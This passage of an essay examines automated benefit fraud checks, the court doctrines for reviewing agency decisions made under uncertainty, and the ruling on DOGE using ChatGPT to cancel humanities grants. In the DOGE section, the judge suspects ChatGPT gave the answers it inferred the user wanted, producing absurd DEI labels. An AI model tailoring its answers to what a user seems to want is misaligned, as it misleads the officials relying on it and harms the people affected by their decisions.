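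Other offices also need to know about the cancellation. Michigan's bankruptcy staff prepared files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were sound. Mendyk said she had misreported her wages by mistake. But in April 2017, two months after the settlement that required the state to review such findings, she signed an agreement in her bankruptcy case admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70.

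Refunds cover only what the agency collected. Michigan's full review led to $20.8 million in refunds, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that it owed refunds in only 13% of one batch of reversed cases, often because it had not collected anything. Some people had lost homes or cars, and Carr reports that some were still failing credit checks years later. Compensating people for those losses requires damages, which tend to come late. In Robodebt, the larger compensation payment came five years after the refunds.

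Before launch, an agency can set aside money to compensate people harmed by errors. If the fraud check's reviewers miss 980 false flags a year and each costs the claimant $1,500, a reserve of about $1.5 million a year would cover the direct losses. Any penalties should go into that reserve until a random recheck has confirmed the findings behind them, so that the agency cannot profit from its own mistakes. The time limit for claiming compensation should start when the agency tells people about the error.

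### Being able to switch it off

Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015 but had to keep MiDAS because it also handled ordinary claims. The state contracted for a $78 million replacement, which it expected in 2025, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) and Bridge Michigan. The new system started on 9 November 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*), more than eleven years after the automatic findings stopped. To move the records, the unemployment agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*).

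The contract for the fraud check should therefore let the agency:

- disable the flags without interrupting payments
- return to the previous version within a day
- export all its data and decision logs in a form that another supplier can use
- get the vendor's help with a handover at a price fixed in advance
- recover the cost of repairing errors that the vendor's faults cause

Vendors will charge more for these terms, especially the last. A small vendor may not be able to pay for a mass error, so the agency should also ask for insurance.

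These measures fail if the agency has too few staff to carry them out. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet, reported that Michigan's agency laid off 400 workers in 2013, the year MiDAS started, and later answered only a tenth of distressed claimants' calls. If screening a claim by hand takes ten minutes, the fraud check's 100,000 claims a year would need about 16,700 hours of work, or ten full-time officials. An agency that has kept only its two reviewers would take five years to screen one year's claims.

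Keeping all ten officials would cancel much of the saving. As a compromise, the agency could keep one official to screen a random tenth of claims by hand. This preserves the skill and provides the comparison the agency needs for renewal, and the official can train others during a long suspension. Until they are ready, the agency has to either pay claims unscreened, which would let through about 167 fraudulent ones a month, or hold them all back, which would delay payment to more than 8,000 honest people.

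## How courts review the choice to automate

An agency that adopts the fraud check before it knows the error rate may have to defend that choice in court. Judges have long reviewed decisions that public bodies made before the facts were settled, mostly about pollution, nuclear power and road safety. American judges usually ask whether such a decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A decision that turns out badly can still pass, because the court looks at what the agency knew and how it reasoned at the time.

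### How much an agency must know before it acts

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, but nobody could say how much of the lead in people's blood came from exhaust fumes and how much from food, water or paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order 5–4. It read "endanger" to include a risk of harm as well as proven harm. It did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", because the statute was precautionary and the evidence was so hard to obtain. The EPA's suspicion was right, and Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead.

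Two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should review science that judges barely understand. David Bazelon thought courts should mainly check that the agency had exposed its reasoning to criticism, because judges who weigh technical evidence rely on their own amateur opinions. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance too, so they had to learn enough to do it.

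The Supreme Court was less willing to accept suspicion in the Benzene case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from much higher exposures, and OSHA had assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit 5–4. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, wrote that OSHA first had to find that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a "significant risk". He said a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be too small, but one in a thousand might well be enough.

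Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that this placed the burden of scientific uncertainty on the workers whom Congress had meant to protect. The two rulings interpret different statutes, so they do not conflict. In 1987 OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided two more cases, 18 days apart. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, although no permanent store existed. The Court unanimously upheld the use of this assumption. It wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, "at the frontiers of science", a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential". It helped that the Commission had discussed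 the uncertainty openly and had offset this optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere in its estimates.

The other case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, began when the government cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts, mostly of a kind that people could detach and never use again. The government concluded that the rule might save few lives. The Court held unanimously that this did not explain why the government had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. It wrote that a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. An agency may act despite "substantial uncertainty", but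 it cannot justify its decision merely by citing that uncertainty.

Until 2024, American courts also deferred to agencies on the law. Under *Chevron* deference, a court accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. The Court left deferential review of facts and policy in place and accepted that Congress can still give an agency discretion. A year later, in a case about a railway in Utah, it repeated the *Baltimore Gas* approach to scientific and predictive judgments.

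European courts have set similar limits. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court held that authorities may act before they have proof, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They first need a scientific assessment that is as thorough as circumstances allow. They may then reject the experts' conclusion, but only for reasons of comparable scientific weight.

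Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had considered in 1978 who may accept such risks on the public's behalf. The case concerned a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The court held that parliament itself must make the fundamental decision to allow nuclear power, and that it had done so in the Atomic Energy Act. Nobody could demand a law that excluded every danger with certainty, because hardly any technology would then be lawful. Parliament might, however, have to reconsider if later developments undermined its decision. (The reactor never went into operation, and its site is now an amusement park.)

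### When the state is the user

All these courts reviewed public bodies that regulated or licensed someone else's technology. The agency running the fraud check uses the technology itself, so the case for deference is weaker.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed people who understood waste storage, but a benefits agency may know much less about its software than the vendor does, as in Arkansas. A judge who defers to such an agency is in effect deferring to the vendor, which no legislature chose.

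In *Ethyl*, the court resolved uncertainty in favour of the people who breathed the lead and against the companies that sold it. A benefits agency that cited *Ethyl* to justify stopping payments on suspicion would instead be resolving uncertainty against the people its system might harm, which puts it closer to the position of the lead companies than to that of the EPA.

A court also has less reason to excuse a benefits agency than the EPA for missing evidence. The EPA could not deliberately expose children to lead to study the effects, but a benefits agency can investigate a few hundred claims to measure how often its system flags claims wrongly.

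Courts still have serious reasons to defer to agencies. The legislature chose the agency to run benefits, and voters can punish the minister responsible but not the judge. Most judges know even less about error rates than the agency does. Strict review would also apply almost entirely to software, because nobody goes to court over an agency's general habit of screening claims by hand, even if its officials make more mistakes than the software would. An agency that fears lawsuits over software might therefore keep the less accurate method.

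These are good reasons for judges not to choose the acceptable error rate themselves, but they don't justify deferring to a judgment the agency never made. Under *State Farm*, a court can accept the decision of an agency that measured a 5% error rate and explained why it was tolerable, and reject the decision of an agency that never considered its system's error rate. This is close to Bazelon's view of the judge's role, but it also needs some of Leventhal's, because a judge who overlooks the base rate may be satisfied with the vendor's claim of 95% accuracy.

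An American court might never review an agency's choice to automate. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final agency action, and a court may treat the purchase of software as internal management until the agency uses the software against someone. A claimant whose payment is stopped can then challenge that decision, but the court may look only at her file.

### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

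In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH), the court could have applied *State Farm* to decisions made with a language model. Judge McMahon decided the case on other grounds, but her opinion describes in detail how the decisions came about.

Before 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) almost never cancelled a grant. Panels of outside scholars, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens all considered an application before the chair decided. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

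Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025. Both were in their twenties, and neither had managed grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

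He then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions with his question about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he did not define. His spreadsheet of answers appears to have about 1,160 rows, so the familiar figure of more than 1,400 is the number of grants cancelled, not the number ChatGPT screened. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI and the others, without that label, as part of a plan to clear away awards from the Biden administration.

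When asked whether they had read the grant applications, Cavanaugh testified, "We did not." They did not look at project websites either. McMahon found nothing to suggest that they had read the NEH's governing statute, which directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage".

Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the project celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and a whaling museum's new exhibition because it would be "inclusive". McMahon thought ChatGPT might have given the answers it inferred Fox wanted. That is plausible, but the record contains no test of it, such as defining DEI and asking a more neutral question about the same descriptions. ChatGPT sometimes answered no. It cleared a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, but not a series of discussions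 about Chinese American veterans.

The government maintained that Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had made the decisions. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure and they had said it to hurry McDonald. The next day, when McDonald asked to spare some grants, he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox sent the cancellation letters from an email address outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

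The letters also misstated the reasons. One version told grantees that their grants did not comply with the terms, although nobody had checked, and it did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

### Three grounds, and one left open

McMahon first held that DOGE had acted without legal power. This claim is hard to win because a court must find that officials plainly exceeded their authority. Here no statute gave DOGE any authority over NEH grants, and an executive order could not create it. The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". The decisions were still DOGE's even though the letters carried McDonald's name.

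The cancellations also violated the First Amendment. The government can choose its own message, but NEH grants support the speech of private scholars and writers, and officials may not withdraw them because they dislike a viewpoint. The government relied on cases that let it decline to subsidise some activities, but McMahon answered that Congress had set the limits in those cases, whereas here it had asked for much of what DOGE cancelled. Many of the DEI labels were wrong, but the violation stood because DOGE had acted on the viewpoint it perceived. Targeting grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was a further violation, based on perceived political association.

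The third ground was equal protection. Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's reasons sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the 1873 mass killing of Black people in Louisiana. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that it counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but nobody had compared the merit of the projects. For example, the only evident difference between the two veterans' programmes was the veterans' ethnicity.

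According to McMahon, the government also suggested that any bias came from ChatGPT. She rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and copied the answers into its lists. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had saved after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason. She held that when the government adopts AI output as part of an official action, that output is the government's own for constitutional purposes. This holding is the part of the ruling most likely to matter in other disputes over automation, although a district court's opinion does not bind other courts.

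McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, although the plaintiffs had made that claim and her opinion lists it near the beginning. ACLS (2026), the scholarly federation after which one of the two lawsuits is named, announced that she had granted summary judgment "on all counts". Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) correctly lists only the three grounds above. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reports that a different judge did call directives behind the cancellation of medical research grants "arbitrary and capricious".

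She left the question open because it was unclear which court could hear it. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some APA challenges to cancelled grants are really contract disputes, which belong in a specialised claims court. The Authors Guild, which brought the other lawsuit, conceded that these orders appeared to bar its APA claim. Since the plaintiffs could get the same relief on other grounds, McMahon chose to wait for a full Supreme Court ruling. The dispute over contracts continues. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

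Earlier in the case, in December 2025, McMahon had relied on *State Farm* when she ordered the government to produce a fuller record, because without DOGE's criteria and methods she could not tell whether anyone had examined the relevant data. If she had also applied the test to the cancellations themselves, they would probably have failed. Fox had not defined his main criterion, and he and Cavanaugh had ignored the applications. They had also passed over the obvious alternative of asking the NEH's specialists to check ChatGPT's answers.

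The judgment requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and notify everyone affected, but not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August. (A separate appeal by ACLS concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.)

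### Two records for the fraud check

If two agencies buy the same fraud check, with the same 5% false-flag rate, and a claimant sues each of them, the outcomes could differ because of what each agency wrote down before launch.

| What the court looks for | Record that would probably survive | Record that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A note of the section that authorises each use of a flag | A general duty to run benefits efficiently |
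| A real problem | A sample showing that officials miss 800 of 2,000 frauds a year | A minister's statement that fraud is widespread |
| Knowledge of the tool | A test on 1,800 honest claims, putting the rate between 4% and 6% | The vendor's claim of 95% accuracy |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Enough reviewers for a 10% false-flag rate, and monthly checks | A sentence saying that some uncertainty remains |
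| Alternatives | A comparison of stopping payments at once, reviewing flags first and sending letters | A comparison with doing nothing |

The failure to consider alternatives would be the easiest defect for a judge to find. Having an official review each flag before payments stop is as obvious an option as airbags were in *State Farm*. In the earlier example, this review saved honest claimants far more than it cost. An agency might have a reason to reject the option, such as a shortage of trained staff, but the agency has to give that reason.

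*Baltimore Gas* would help the first agency if the agency's predictions turned out to be wrong. Nobody can know before launch how fraudsters will adapt or how many honest people will ignore a letter. An agency that admitted this and planned for a 10% rate should not lose merely because the rate reached 12%. It would have a much weaker defence if its monthly checks showed 12% and it did nothing. The German court's point about reconsidering a decision when circumstances change applies here, though that duty fell on parliament.

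A court would not have to defer to either agency's reading of the law. If the statute requires the director to be "satisfied" before she stops a payment, an American federal judge would decide what that word means under *Loper Bright*. The judge could respect the agency's experience, but would not have to accept its view that an automated flag is enough.

Courts might reach different conclusions if the agency considered the alternatives carefully but tested only 59 honest claims. That record would probably satisfy the English *Tameside* duty, and an American court might accept it too. The agency would have more trouble under the *Pfizer* standard, which requires an assessment to be as thorough as circumstances allow, because testing 299 claims would have cost little more.

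If the second agency lost, an American court would normally send the decision back, and the agency could adopt the same system again with better evidence, as OSHA did with its benzene limit. But the agency could not defend the original decision with reasons its lawyers thought of after the lawsuit began.

An agency also needs to keep evidence of its original reasons. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and lost some messages through automatic deletion. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. Without such messages, a claimant challenging a fraud check might have no evidence of why the agency chose it.
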